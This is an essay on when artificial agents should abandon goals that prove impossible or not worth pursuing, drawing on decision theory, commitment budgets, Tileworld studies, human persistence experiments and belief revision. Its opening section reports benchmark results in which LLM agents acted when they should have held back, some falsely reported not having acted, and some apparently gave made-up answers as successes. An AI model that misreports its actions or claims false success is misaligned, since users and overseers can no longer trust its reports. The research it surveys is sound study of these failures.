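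In a test of 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each pair had one version where the model should act and one where it shouldn't. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. On average, models passed 81% of the tasks where they should act and 59% of those where they shouldn't. A model that succeeded at the possible version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to refrain from the other version.

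Most of these tasks aren't impossible, though. Liu and colleagues use eight reasons not to act, and only two of them, a missing tool and a failing tool, concern what the agent is able to do. The other six include ambiguous instructions, conflicting evidence and actions with serious consequences. Models did better than average on the two reasons closest to impossibility. They got both halves right in 67% of pairs with a missing tool, compared with 28% of pairs with conflicting evidence.

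Many agents failed even though they had the information they needed. In the scenarios where the agent discovers the problem only by using its tools, 74% of the agents that failed to hold back had already received a result that revealed it. In the unsolvable planning tasks in English, too, agents had the evidence but didn't always conclude that the goal was impossible.

### Do these agents claim to have succeeded?

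The theorem about blind agents would be most relevant if agents that failed to recognize that a goal was impossible then claimed success. Neither study measures this directly, but each contains some evidence about it.

Liu and colleagues sort the outcomes of tasks where an agent should hold back. In 60% of runs, the agent refrained from the forbidden action and said so. In 18%, it refrained without explaining that there was a problem. In 20%, it neither refrained nor objected, and they say the user then receives a "confidently wrong" result. That 20% is the closest they come to counting false successes, but it includes tasks that the agent could have completed and shouldn't have.

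In the remaining 2.6% of runs, the agent acted and then claimed that it hadn't. These reports are also false, but they understate what the agent did, so they don't count as false claims of success.

Cheng and colleagues' evidence is harder to interpret. They report that agents sometimes "correctly completed" tasks that were supposed to be impossible, 223 times for GPT-5.5 and 678 times for Qwen3.5-9B. But for every model and every collection of tasks, this count matches the number of tasks on which the model carried on. The researchers also counted the tokens used in failed runs, and there would have been no failed runs if all of those attempts had succeeded. The table therefore probably counts every run in which the model continued, whether or not it got the right answer.

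They also checked 100 of these cases by hand, and in 91 the model had given a final answer without using any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had seen the answers during training. If so, the task was impossible with the tools provided, but the model could still answer from memory. Where the model didn't know the answer, it must have made one up, which would be a false claim of success. We can't tell from the published figures how often each happened.

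Even a clean count of false claims wouldn't show that an agent was blindly committed, because a model's answer, like the courier's report, may not reflect anything we could call a belief. These runs also all ended. In Cheng and colleagues' study, failed runs used at most about 10,000 tokens on average, so the agents wasted effort but came nowhere near persisting forever. The silent runs in Liu and colleagues' study ended without the agent announcing either success or impossibility. A blind or single-minded agent in the theory could not stop this way while its goal still seemed possible. Real agents can stop simply because they run out of time or produce a last message, but the logics don't allow for this.

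Finally, Cheng and colleagues ask each model for a verdict before it has tried anything. That tests whether the model notices a missing precondition, but not whether it would give up after twenty failures, and an agent might be good at one and bad at the other.

### When a small chance is enough to continue

An agent that follows Cromwell's rule never treats a goal as impossible, but it can still give up, because its credence can fall below its giving-up threshold without reaching zero. It may go on forever if the value of success has no limit, if it ignores the time and resources each attempt uses, or if it learns too little from its failures.

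**A prize that keeps growing.** If the value of the beer is fixed, Willie eventually stops calling the shop. But suppose the owner gets thirstier, so that the beer's value grows by a factor of 1.5 after every failed call. Each failure also multiplies the odds that the shop is open by 0.7. Since 0.7 × 1.5 is 1.05, the beer's value grows faster than the odds fall, and every further call has a positive expected value. There is a 20% chance that the shop has closed, in which case Willie will call it forever, because the expected value never gives it a reason to stop.

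**Attempts that seem free.** The giving-up threshold is proportional to the cost of an attempt. If Willie's designer sets the cost of a call at 0.02 instead of 2, Willie makes 25 calls instead of 12 for a beer worth 100. If the cost is zero, the threshold is zero, and Willie never stops. Few attempts are free in practice, but designers can easily forget to count the owner's waiting time or the other jobs Willie could be doing. A language model that doesn't count the cost of its tokens has no reason of this kind to stop, even though its user pays for them.

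Imagine that Willie wants a beer and has an endless list of shops, each of which he calls once. Each shop has a 0.8 chance of being open and, if open, a 0.3 chance of answering, so a call succeeds with probability 0.24. If the shops are independent, a failure at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Willie should keep calling, and will almost certainly get a beer before long.

However, today might be a public holiday on which every shop is closed. If Willie gives that possibility a credence of zero, it will work through the list forever. If Willie starts with a credence of just 1%, each failure makes a holiday more likely, and after 26 failures the next call is no longer worth making. Whether Willie stops here depends on whether it gives any credence to an explanation on which all its attempts fail together.

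### Fanaticism about tiny probabilities

A growing prize is an example of a general problem philosophers call fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) discusses the view that for any certain gain and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize so large that having that probability of winning it is better than the certain gain. Anyone who maximises expected value must accept this view if there is no limit on how valuable an outcome can be.

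This means that an agent's giving-up threshold has no lowest value. However low its credence that the goal is reachable, a large enough prize would make another attempt worthwhile. Unlike a blind agent, it still gives up on an ordinary beer, but it could spend everything it has on a goal that is almost certainly out of reach. It is also easy to exploit. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story "Pascal's Mugging", an unarmed mugger talks his victim into handing over his wallet by promising an ever larger reward. An agent can resist to some extent by believing large promises less than small ones, but this protects it only if its credence falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows.

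It is surprisingly difficult to reject fanaticism without accepting something that seems just as bad. Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show why with a chain of trades. Suppose, to use our own numbers, that a patient is certain to have one more year of good life. A doctor offers her a 99% chance of ten years instead, with immediate death otherwise. That seems a good trade. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.99. After 1,000 trades, the patient has a 1 in 23,000 chance of an unimaginably long life, and will otherwise die immediately.

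There are three ways to respond, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of how to value gambles must accept one of them:

- The patient should make all the trades. They call this *reckless*, because she gives up a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one.
- At some point, she may refuse. This is *timid*, because she turns down a far larger prize to avoid a very small increase in risk, and the argument works however much larger we make the prize.
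- Each trade is an improvement, but the last gamble is still not better than the first year. This denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Wilkinson accepts that the reckless answer looks wrong but thinks the alternatives are worse. One reason is that people who reject fanaticism must let their decisions depend on distant events they can't affect. The two best-known remedies illustrate this difficulty and others.

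#### Limiting how much an outcome can be worth

The first remedy is *bounded utility*, which caps how much any outcome can be worth. If Willie's designer sets the cap at 10,000 and each call to the shop lowers utility by 2, Willie makes at most 25 calls, whatever anyone promises. Once the prize's value reaches the cap, it stops growing, and Willie's falling credence then ends the calls.

Bounding an agent's utility can make it timid, so that it gives up enormous gains to avoid tiny risks. Suppose a rescue organisation gives no weight to lives saved beyond the first million. It can either save a million people for certain or take a gamble that saves a billion with probability 0.999999 and otherwise saves nobody. By that standard it should choose the million, since the gamble adds a tiny risk and no benefit. Most people would find that appalling. A utility function that levels off gradually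 is less crude, but it leads to the same kind of choice near the limit.

If the limit applies to all the good in the world, the value of another rescue depends on how much good there already is, including in the distant past. The organisation might therefore have to find out how happy people were in ancient Egypt before deciding whether to launch a boat. It could avoid this by counting only the good it does itself, but then two organisations with different histories should make different choices about the same emergency.

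Bounded utility doesn't help with attempts that seem free, either. If a call costs nothing, the threshold is zero whatever the limit.

#### Ignoring very small probabilities

The other remedy is to treat any probability below some cut-off as zero. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, suggested a cut-off of 1 in 10,000. He estimated that a healthy man of 56 had roughly this chance of dying within a day, and observed that such a man doesn't worry about it.

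Suppose Willie ignores any call whose chance of success is below 1 in 1,000. It then stops after 20 failures, whether the beer is worth 10,000 or a million. This protects Willie from extravagant promises, but it also makes Willie ignore good reasons to continue. If the beer is worth a million, Willie won't make a 21st call, even though that call would gain about 950 on average and cost only 2. If the chance of success were slightly higher, Willie would count the full million and call again.

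The rule also depends on what counts as one attempt. Suppose a wreck is certain to be somewhere in an area of seabed that searchers have divided into 100,000 equal squares. The chance of finding it in any particular square is 1 in 100,000, which is below Buffon's cut-off. If the searchers judge each square separately, they will never lower the sonar, although a complete search with good equipment would find the wreck. This is the lottery paradox again, but here it affects what people do as well as what they believe.

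One correction is to apply the cut-off to the chance that the whole remaining search will succeed. The searchers would then begin, because that chance is close to 1. Willie's chance of getting through to the shop can't be higher than its credence that the shop is open, so with a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 it would still stop, after 24 failures instead of 20. But it would stop after at most 24 failures even if it were calling an ambulance.

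## Why not weigh costs and benefits at every step?

The point of committing to a goal is to avoid reconsidering it at every step, but an agent that weighs costs and benefits has to compare the expected value of each attempt with its cost before making it. Such an agent doesn't seem to need a separate rule about impossible goals, because an attempt with no chance of success is never worth its cost, so the agent will stop anyway.

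### Joe's trip to Mars

Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, argues that it is too strict to make an agent keep a goal until it believes the goal is impossible. In his example, Joe intends to go to Mars but then realises that he doesn't want to suffer through the training. He hasn't been to Mars and doesn't believe that getting there is impossible, so the definition of a persistent goal doesn't let him drop it. Letting him drop the goal when his reason for it lapses doesn't help, because his reason is to go down in history as a pioneer of space travel, and he still wants that.

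Replacing "impossible" with "too expensive to try" would let Joe give up, because the trip isn't worth the training. But Singh points out that this leaves only one rule, to keep an intention as long as it is worth keeping. He calls that a tautology, since a rational agent does whatever it believes is best, all things considered. If Joe works out what is best for him at every moment, he will do the same things whether or not he has formed an intention, so forming one saves him no thought.

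The objection also applies if we write "the beer is worth another attempt" into Willie's goal as the reason for pursuing it. Willie can then stop at the right time, but only if it keeps track of whether another attempt is worthwhile.

Singh's charge is perhaps a little too strong. A rule about when to drop an intention doesn't specify how often the agent should check whether to drop it, so Joe could follow the loosened rule and think about Mars only once a month. He would then get some benefit from having an intention, but all of it would come from his schedule of checks, which neither version of the rule includes.

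### A budget for effort

Singh's alternative treats commitment as a quantity. When an agent adopts a goal, it sets its commitment equal to the utility it expects from achieving that goal. Each action it takes for the goal reduces the commitment by the action's cost, so a commitment of c falls to c − u after an action that costs u.

The agent can pursue the goal p without deliberating again until every action it could take for p would use more commitment than it has left. It must then decide whether to drop the goal or give it a new budget.

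Suppose you are committed to being at the airport by six. Singh says you would try to hail more than one taxi, and if none came, you might walk to a better spot, rent a car or ask a friend for a lift. A sensible budget covers all of these but not hijacking a bus.

Budgets also explain how Joe can give up on Mars and still want to be famous. Going to Mars is his means to fame, so everything he does to get there draws on both budgets. If the budget for Mars were larger, the budget for fame would run out first, and Joe would be training for a trip that no longer served his purpose. Singh concludes that a rational agent is never more committed to a means than to its end.

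To see how well a budget works, suppose Willie is about to telephone the shop that may have closed. As before, the beer is worth 100, each call costs 2, Willie's credence that the shop is open is 0.8, and an open shop answers three calls in ten. The beer's expected value is 0.8 × 100 = 80, so Willie's budget is 80, enough for 40 calls. The table compares this budget with weighing every call, and with a smaller budget of 24. The gains are averages after subtracting the cost of the calls and any deliberation.

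| How Willie decides | Most calls it will make | Gain if deliberating is free | Gain if deliberating costs 4 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs every call | 12 (8 if deliberating costs 4) | 69 | 50 |
| Budget of 80 | 40 | 59 | 54 |
| Budget of 24 | 12 | 69 | 64 |

If deliberating is free, Willie does better by weighing every call than by setting a budget of 80, which leads it to make 28 calls too many when the shop has closed. If deliberating costs 4, the budget of 80 does better than weighing every call, because Willie usually deliberates only once, but a budget of 24 does best. The expected value of the beer limits what the whole search may cost, and the next call stops being worthwhile long before Willie reaches that limit. To find the smaller budget, Willie has to work out in advance how fast failures should lower its credence. The table's figures are based on this taking no longer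 than any other deliberation.

A budget can also fail because it depends only on effort, not on evidence. Suppose that after three calls, a neighbour tells Willie that the shop closed for good last year. Willie has spent only 6 of its 80, so its budget still allows 37 calls. Singh's theory requires an agent to deliberate *eventually* if it believes its goal is impossible, but that could mean after the fortieth call. And if calls cost nothing, Willie's budget never runs out.

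A budget that is too small does much less harm. With a budget of 10, Willie would deliberate after five failures, find that its credence was still 0.40, and set a new budget. An agent that isn't sure how much to commit should therefore start with a small budget, unless deliberating takes a lot of time or other resources.

### Bold and cautious agents

How often an agent should reconsider also depends on how fast the world changes. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this with the Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear. Pollack and Ringuette had introduced the Tileworld a year earlier as a simplified model of a robot delivering messages in an office. In their version, the agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes, while in later versions it only has to reach a hole before the hole disappears.

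Kinny and Georgeff compared agents that differed in how often they reconsidered. A *cautious* agent reconsiders at every step, and a *bold* agent doesn't reconsider until it has finished its current plan. Others reconsidered after a fixed number of steps. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

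In a fast-changing Tileworld, goals often become unreachable. If a bold agent's hole disappears, the agent keeps walking to where the hole used to be. It is even more stubborn than an agent with a persistent goal, which would stop once it believed the hole was gone for good.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), added an agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. Their grid was 20 squares wide, and the agent could see all of it. Each hole was worth 10 points and lasted between 240 and 960 time steps. They varied the rate of change, which they call *dynamism*, from 1 to 80, and the time needed to make a plan from 0 to 4 steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps each. They measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest score possible.

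When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one up to a dynamism of about 28 and worse above that. If we read dynamism as the number of time steps that pass for each of the agent's moves, a hole lasts about 9 to 34 moves at a dynamism of 28. Crossing the grid takes 19 moves, so a bold agent would often arrive too late.

It is odd that the bold agent won at all when planning was free, since it had no planning time to save. Schut and Wooldridge say only that it makes sense to stick with a plan in a world that is unlikely to change. Another possible reason is that their agents always choose the nearest hole. An agent that reconsiders at every step may keep turning towards new holes and lose the ones it had almost reached. If so, frequent reconsideration can do harm even when it is free, because the agent applies a poor decision rule more often.

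The agent that decides for itself uses a simple test. It keeps going if

> distance to its chosen hole < average distance to a square on the grid / estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated

and otherwise deliberates. Suppose its hole is 6 moves away and the average distance is 10. If it expects that one new hole has appeared, the right-hand side is 10, and it keeps going. If it expects two, the right-hand side is 5, and it deliberates.

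When planning took no time, the adaptive agent did better than both others at every rate of change. When planning took longer, it was about as effective as the bold agent, although it made far fewer moves. Slower planning hurt the cautious agent's performance most, because it replanned after every step. The adaptive agent's test doesn't account for planning time, which may be one reason it lost its lead in effectiveness. It deliberated more often when planning was slow, because more holes appeared while it planned.

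### Choosing when to check

An agent that checks at fixed intervals needs to know only how fast things change and what a check costs. Suppose that working towards a goal costs Willie 1 a minute, a check costs 4, and there is a 0.5% chance in each minute that the goal goes out of reach without Willie noticing. If Willie checks every k minutes, the checks cost 4/k a minute. When the goal goes out of reach, Willie wastes about k/2 minutes before the next check, which adds 0.005 × k/2 a minute on average. The total is lowest when

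> k = √(2 × 4 / 0.005) = 40 minutes

Willie should check every 20 minutes if the goal were four times as likely to go out of reach, but only every 80 minutes if each check took four times as much effort.

But an agent that checks by the clock ignores what has happened since the last check. Willie should reconsider if it hears glass breaking in the cellar, even if the next check isn't due for half an hour. An agent can do this by watching the features of the world that its plan depends on, an approach Schut and Wooldridge attribute to Veloso and colleagues. If one of those features changes, the agent has a reason to make a new plan.

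Waiting for a surprise doesn't work when bad news arrives gradually. Willie's first call to the shop has a 76% chance of failing. After ten failures, the next call has a 97% chance of failing, so each failure is less surprising than the one before. If Willie reconsidered only when something unexpected happened, it might never reconsider, even as its credence that the shop is open fell from 0.8 to almost zero. Willie also needs a clock or a budget to prompt it to reconsider.

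In principle, an agent could avoid both problems by checking whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost. Schut and Wooldridge take this idea from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat deliberation as another action. The value of deliberating is the improvement the agent expects in its next action, minus the cost of the time spent deliberating. If there is a 10% chance that checking would lead Willie to stop and save 30, the expected gain is 3, so checking is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

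However, the agent now has to calculate the value of deliberating, which also takes time. Schut and Wooldridge simplified this calculation by giving their agent the rates at which holes appear and disappear, which they admit is a demanding assumption. An agent outside a simulation would have to learn these rates.

Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, argues that any such check must be much cheaper than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate all the time. He finds fault with most existing policies:

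- An agent that reconsiders at fixed intervals responds only to the passage of time, when it should respond to changes in its surroundings or in what it wants.
- An agent could reconsider whenever an alternative was sufficiently more desirable than its current goal. But working out how desirable something is overall is most of what deliberation consists of, so this check would cost about as much as deliberating.
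- Schut and Wooldridge's test is cheap, but it leaves out other things that matter, such as how close the new holes are. Cariani also doubts that comparing two such rough numbers amounts to reasoning about whether to reason.

His own proposal uses what he calls *known determinants* of desirability, which are factors the agent can assess with almost no computation. In the Tileworld, these include a hole's point value and its distance. The agent reconsiders if a new option beats its current goal on at least one factor by more than the threshold set for that factor. An agent heading for a hole worth 3 points might therefore deliberate when one worth 7 appears, even if the new hole turns out to be too far away.

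The proposal seems sensible, though Cariani hasn't yet tested it in simulations. It also has a gap for our purposes, because only a new option can trigger reconsideration. If the last bottle breaks and nothing better turns up, the rule gives Willie no reason to reconsider. Cariani mentions that people also reconsider for other reasons, such as learning that a show has been postponed, but his formal rule doesn't cover such cases. A designer could fill the gap by making "the goal is still reachable" one of the factors the agent watches.

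### How people hold on to goals

People don't seem to weigh costs and benefits afresh at every step. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked 50 students to guide a hungry character to either of two equally distant restaurants on a 15 × 15 grid, using as few steps as possible. They warned the students that random drifts would sometimes push the character off course. But in the tenth and last round, as soon as a student made a move that favoured one restaurant, the program deliberately pushed the character the other way, making the other restaurant closer.

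Of the 50 students, 35 (70%) still went to the restaurant they had first chosen. A program that works out the best move at every step, regardless of which restaurant it has been heading for, never went to the original restaurant after the push in 50 runs. In a second experiment, with 20 people, the push left the character equally far from both restaurants. Of the 20 people, 19 kept to their first choice, while the program did so in 11 of 20 runs, about what chance would produce.

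People also gave up options before they had to. At some crossroads, one path led to both restaurants and the other to only one, and the two paths were equally short for someone who had already chosen a restaurant. People who reached the crossroads after four steps took the path to only one restaurant 86% of the time. Those who started at the crossroads showed no such preference, and in an online version of the experiment they preferred the path to both. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people need time to form an intention before they start to protect it.

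These experiments show that people persist, but not that persisting is foolish. In the first experiment, the original restaurant was only two steps further away than the other one after the push, so a student who didn't look again lost very little, while the program could recalculate without penalty. Both restaurants were also always reachable, so the results show how people respond to a better alternative, not to an impossible goal.

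People may persist too long even when they can switch freely. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, had people collect three kinds of token, with a reward for each set of seven. People could switch between kinds without penalty and keep their incomplete sets. Every 30 rounds, a different kind became the easiest to get. Suppose you have five cats and no hats, and in each round you can now try for a cat, with a 20% chance of success, or a hat, with an 80% chance. On average, you need ten more rounds to finish the cats but fewer than nine to collect seven hats.

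When the easiest token didn't belong to the fullest set, people chose the fullest set more often than the easiest token. This is sometimes the right choice, because someone with six cats would need only five rounds to finish the set. But people chose the easiest token less often than a program designed to finish sets quickly, even in the second half of each 30-round block, when they had had time to learn which token was easiest. Aenugu and O'Doherty explain this with a model in which progress towards a goal gives the goal extra value that persists after progress has slowed.

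*The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) reviews the evidence and suggests three reasons why people stick with a goal instead of weighing costs and benefits at every step. The first, a familiar one, is that a settled goal saves thought.

Their second reason is that people's preferences shift at bad moments. You may prefer a home-cooked meal all day but briefly prefer a takeaway as you walk past one. If you weigh the options again at that moment, you will choose badly, however quickly you can think. This makes Joe's case less clear than Singh suggests. Joe may have learned something about what he would have to sacrifice for the training, or he may just be having a bad morning, and an agent that weighs everything at every step can't easily tell which.

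Third, goals motivate people when the real benefits are distant or vague. Holton and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. People may take up a sport for exercise or company, but during a game they mostly want to win. Wanting to win helps them play, but it can keep them playing after the game has stopped being good for them.

People who persist with a goal can still respond to bad news about it. Holton and colleagues distinguish *temptation*, when an alternative becomes more attractive, from *frustration*, when the current goal loses value. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* describes an experiment in which both affected people's decisions less as they got closer to a goal, but the value of the alternatives lost more of its influence than the value of the goal. People became worse at noticing better options but still responded when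 their own goal deteriorated. We would want roughly the same from Willie, which should ignore most other drinks on its way to the cellar but respond if it hears glass breaking.

There is also evidence that people should give up more readily. Nautilus' *The Surprising Benefits of Giving Up* describes a review of 235 studies, which found that adjusting a goal when it proves difficult is often "a more appropriate and beneficial response" than persisting. This is compatible with the case for commitment, because someone can ignore passing temptations and still change course after serious setbacks.

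### Is a separate test for impossibility worth having?

If Willie could think instantly and its judgement never wavered, a separate test would add nothing, because weighing every call would already make it stop. For an agent with limited time, whether a separate test is worthwhile depends on how long it takes. Running a full test at every step would leave the agent little time for anything else, because proving that no plan exists can take far longer than working out whether the next attempt is worthwhile.

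However, some signs of impossibility take almost no effort to recognise. Suppose half of all closed shops have disconnected their telephones, so callers immediately hear a recorded message. There is then a 10% chance that Willie's shop has closed and that Willie will learn this on its first call. If Willie has a budget of 80 and stops when it hears the message, it avoids 39 useless calls, which would have cost 78. Listening for the message is therefore worth 7.8 on average. With the better budget of 24, Willie avoids only 11 calls, and listening is worth 2.2. The test is therefore most useful to an agent that has set its budget badly, which is likely if the agent is in a hurry.

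Such signs also differ from other bad news. If the price of beer doubles, Willie has to consider how much the owner wants one and what else it could fetch. If the shop has closed for good and there is no other source of beer, neither matters. Cariani observes that if a quick check could always predict the result of deliberation, the agent wouldn't need to deliberate. For most reasons to stop, no such check exists, but a broken last bottle or a missed deadline comes close. Willie can give up immediately on seeing one of these signs, while a price rise, an unexpected delay or an exhausted budget should only make Willie reconsider.

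## What if the evidence changes after the agent has given up?

Any sign that a goal is unreachable can be misleading. For example, what seemed to be the last bottle breaks, but Willie later finds another behind the freezer, or a shop that seemed to have closed for good gets a new owner. An agent therefore needs to be able to drop its belief that a goal is impossible.

If the agent deleted the goal when it gave up, taking back the belief that the goal was unreachable won't restore the goal. Willie would know about the bottle behind the freezer but have no reason to fetch it. It would also have lost everything it knew about the goal, such as who wanted the beer, how much it mattered and which shops Willie had already called. The definition of a persistent goal doesn't cover what happens after the agent drops it.

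### How to take back a belief

The standard theory of how to change beliefs is known as AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. An agent that learns something new should accept it, keep its beliefs consistent and give up as little as possible of what it believed before. Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, restate the theory as six conditions, which they take from Katsuno and Mendelzon. Three of them do most of the work:

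- The agent believes the new information afterwards.
- If the new information is compatible with its old beliefs, the agent adds it and gives up nothing.
- Unless the new information contradicts itself, the agent's beliefs are consistent afterwards.

Suppose Willie believes that the shop has closed for good and that the owner will therefore never have a beer. The owner then says that the shop is open. Willie must stop believing that the shop has closed, but the conditions let Willie keep believing that the owner will never have a beer, because an open shop might never sell Willie one. For example, Willie could conclude that the shop no longer stocks beer.

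Whether Willie does this depends on what it finds plausible. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that an agent meets all six conditions exactly when it acts as if it ranked the possible worlds by plausibility and, on learning something, moved to the most plausible worlds in which it is true. Willie's ranking might be:

1. The shop has closed, and the owner will never have a beer.
2. The shop is open and sells beer.
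3. The shop is open but will never sell Willie a beer.

Before the owner speaks, only the worlds in rank 1 are belief-accessible. Afterwards, Willie moves to rank 2 and believes it can get a beer. If Willie had ranked the last two in the opposite order, it would still believe the goal impossible.

The ranking still includes the worlds the agent has rejected, so the agent can revise a belief it held without any doubt. Updating by Bayes' theorem can't do this, because it never raises a credence of exactly zero.

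### Keeping a record of requests

A goal can return in the same way if the agent keeps it in reserve. Shapiro and Brewka, in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, describe an agent that does this. They started from an earlier model in which an agent adopts goals when somebody requests them and keeps each one until that person cancels the request, even if the agent believes the goal is impossible. In their version, the agent still keeps every request on record, but it works out which ones to pursue from what it currently believes:

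1. It lists all the requests that nobody has cancelled, in order of priority.
2. It starts with the most important request and works down the list.
3. It adds a request to its goals if its beliefs leave open at least one future in which that request and all those it has already added come true. Otherwise it skips the request.

Suppose Willie's owner wants a pizza, which costs 8 euros, and a beer, which costs 5. The pizza has priority. The table shows what Willie pursues as its beliefs change, provided it hasn't yet spent any money.

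| What Willie learns | Goals it pursues |
|---|---|
| It has 10 euros, and both shops are open | Pizza |
| The pizzeria has closed for good | Beer |
| That was a mistake, and the pizzeria is open | Pizza |
| There are another 5 euros in a drawer | Pizza and beer |

In the first row, Willie can get the pizza or the beer, but not both. If it had both goals before it counted its money, realism would now require it to drop one, because no future it considers possible contains both. But the BEFORE clause in the definition of a persistent goal forbids it to drop either, because it doesn't believe that either is unreachable. Willie can resolve this conflict only by predicting that it will buy the pizza and concluding that it will never get the beer. Shapiro and Brewka's agent can drop the beer without believing this, as long as the beer is incompatible with something more important.

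An agent can easily overlook such conflicts if it checks its goals one at a time. Van Zee and Doder (2016), in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective*, found this fault in an earlier logic. Their example is a researcher who can afford to attend either a workshop or the conference that follows it, but not both. If she skips the workshop, she has enough money for each event at the time it starts, so the earlier logic approved a plan to attend both. Van Zee and Doder instead test whether the agent can carry out the whole sequence, given that each step uses up money that later steps need.

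Shapiro and Brewka prove that their agent's goals are always consistent and never include anything it believes impossible. They also prove that the agent adopts a new request if that request has the highest priority and is compatible with its beliefs, as long as hearing the request doesn't change those beliefs. A drawback of the strict order of priority is that if the owner also wanted three small things that cost 10 euros altogether, Willie would still buy the pizza first, even if the three things together mattered more.

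An agent doesn't resume a cancelled request. If the owner says "Never mind", Willie removes the beer from the record, and finding 5 euros in a drawer makes no difference. When a goal merely seems impossible, the request stays on record. Shapiro and Brewka suggest treating success in the same way, so that an agent resumes a goal if it discovers it was wrong about having achieved it. Willie could then fetch another beer if it learned that a guest had taken the one it left on the table.

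### Should beliefs or intentions give way?

Shapiro and Brewka's agent changes its beliefs first and then adjusts its goals to fit them. Van Zee and colleagues use the same order and explain that it avoids wishful thinking, in which an agent believes something because it wants or intends it. The blindly committed Willie, which refused to believe that the cellar was bare, is an extreme example of wishful thinking.

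In *Postulates for revising BDI structures* (Grant, Kraus and colleagues, 2010), the agent also revises its beliefs first, but it then uses them to choose the set of intentions with the greatest benefit. Benefit is the value of the desires those intentions would satisfy minus the cost of the actions. If several sets are equally good, the agent picks the one closest to its old intentions. One reason for this tie-break is that it makes the agent easier for other people to predict.

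An agent can return to a dropped intention if it still has the desire behind it and no other plan has become better. In one example, a traveller wants to fly from Paris to London. Taking a taxi to the airport would get him there early enough for a good meal, and this plan has a benefit of 510. Taking the bus and bringing food has a benefit of 495. If the taxi drivers go on strike, he switches to the bus but keeps his desire for a good meal, so he goes back to the taxi when the strike ends. If the two plans had been equally good, he would have stayed with the bus.

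Grant and colleagues also describe a case in which an agent changes his beliefs to fit an instruction. The traveller's wife tells him to buy a present for their son at the airport. He had no reason to think he could get one there, but he now believes he can, so that he can form the intention. He also gives up any belief that he already has a present. Grant and colleagues justify this by assuming that the person giving the instruction knows more than the agent does. Her instruction is then evidence, so his new beliefs aren't wishful thinking. This would be a poor rule for Willie, because an owner who demands a beer usually doesn't know whether any is left.

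In van Zee and colleagues' account, an agent adopts a new intention if it could carry out that intention alone, even if it has to discard all its others. It then keeps as many of the old ones as it can. After the change, it can hold only the new intention and those it held just before, so an intention it dropped earlier returns only if the agent adopts it again as a new one.

Suppose a robot called Bobby intends to buy food and then cleaning equipment. It believes it can afford both, and finds it less plausible that it can afford either one but not both. It then learns that it can't afford both. In one version of the theory, the agent keeps whichever intention comes first, so Bobby still intends to buy the food but no longer the equipment. If it later learns that it can afford both after all, its old belief returns, but its intention to buy the equipment doesn't. It will buy only the food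 unless somebody tells it again to buy the equipment. In van Zee and colleagues' design, a separate planner supplies the intentions, so the planner would have to keep a record of what Bobby had dropped.

Another of their examples shows that the order in which news arrives can also matter. An agent intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. It learns that it can't eat after the dentist, and it also decides to see a film at the time of the meal. If it considers both changes together, it will go to the dentist and then to the film. If it considers the news about eating first, it may cancel the dentist to save the meal, and then cancel the meal to see the film. It then no longer has a reason to skip the dentist, and if it had kept a record of what it dropped, it could restore the appointment.

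The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes a long debate about a similar question for beliefs. Under the *recovery postulate*, an agent that removes a belief and then puts it back regains all its original beliefs. The corresponding rule for goals would be that an agent regains a goal it dropped because it seemed impossible, once it finds out that this was a mistake. This seems right when nothing else has changed, but in practice something often has. For example, the owner may have gone to bed, or Willie may have spent the money.

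### Suspending and aborting a goal

An agent that expects a goal to become reachable again can suspend it. *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of Alice, an office worker who asks her software assistant to book her travel to a conference and later to buy her a laptop. She can't afford both, and the laptop matters less. The assistant may abort the purchase if no more money is coming, but suspending it makes more sense if Alice expects more funding soon.

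When the assistant suspends a goal, it attaches a *reconsideration condition*, such as "the budget has increased". Once the condition is true, it reconsiders the goal. By default it resumes the goal, but a designer can have it deliberate first, because by then Alice may no longer need a laptop or may have a more urgent use for the money.

Stopping also takes some care if the agent has already involved other people. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2015), in *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents*, distinguish dropping a goal, where the agent just stops working on it, from aborting it, where the agent can first clean up what it leaves behind. Suppose Alice's assistant is helping her submit a paper and has asked her manager for permission to publish it. If Alice suspends work on the paper to do something more urgent, the assistant withdraws the request so that the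 manager doesn't waste time on it, then sends a new one when she resumes. If she then finds that she can't attend the conference, the assistant aborts the goal by withdrawing the request again and cancelling the number that the company had given the paper.

When a goal has subgoals, the order in which the agent should stop them depends on whether it is aborting or suspending the goal. When it aborts a goal, it cleans up the subgoals before the main goal. When it suspends a goal, it starts with the main goal, because suspending that may mean aborting some of the subgoals.

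Harland and colleagues leave open when an agent should suspend a goal and when it should abort it. An agent has a reason to abort a goal if it believes the goal will never be achieved, and a reason to suspend it if it believes the goal is out of reach for now. Since either belief may be mistaken, it is sensible to keep a record even of an aborted goal, which takes very little memory.

### When the world itself can change

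An agent may also have been right that a goal was out of reach, but the goal may have come within reach since then. The formula that lowers Willie's credence with each failed call assumes that the shop stays either open or closed throughout. If the shop can reopen, old failed calls should count for less.

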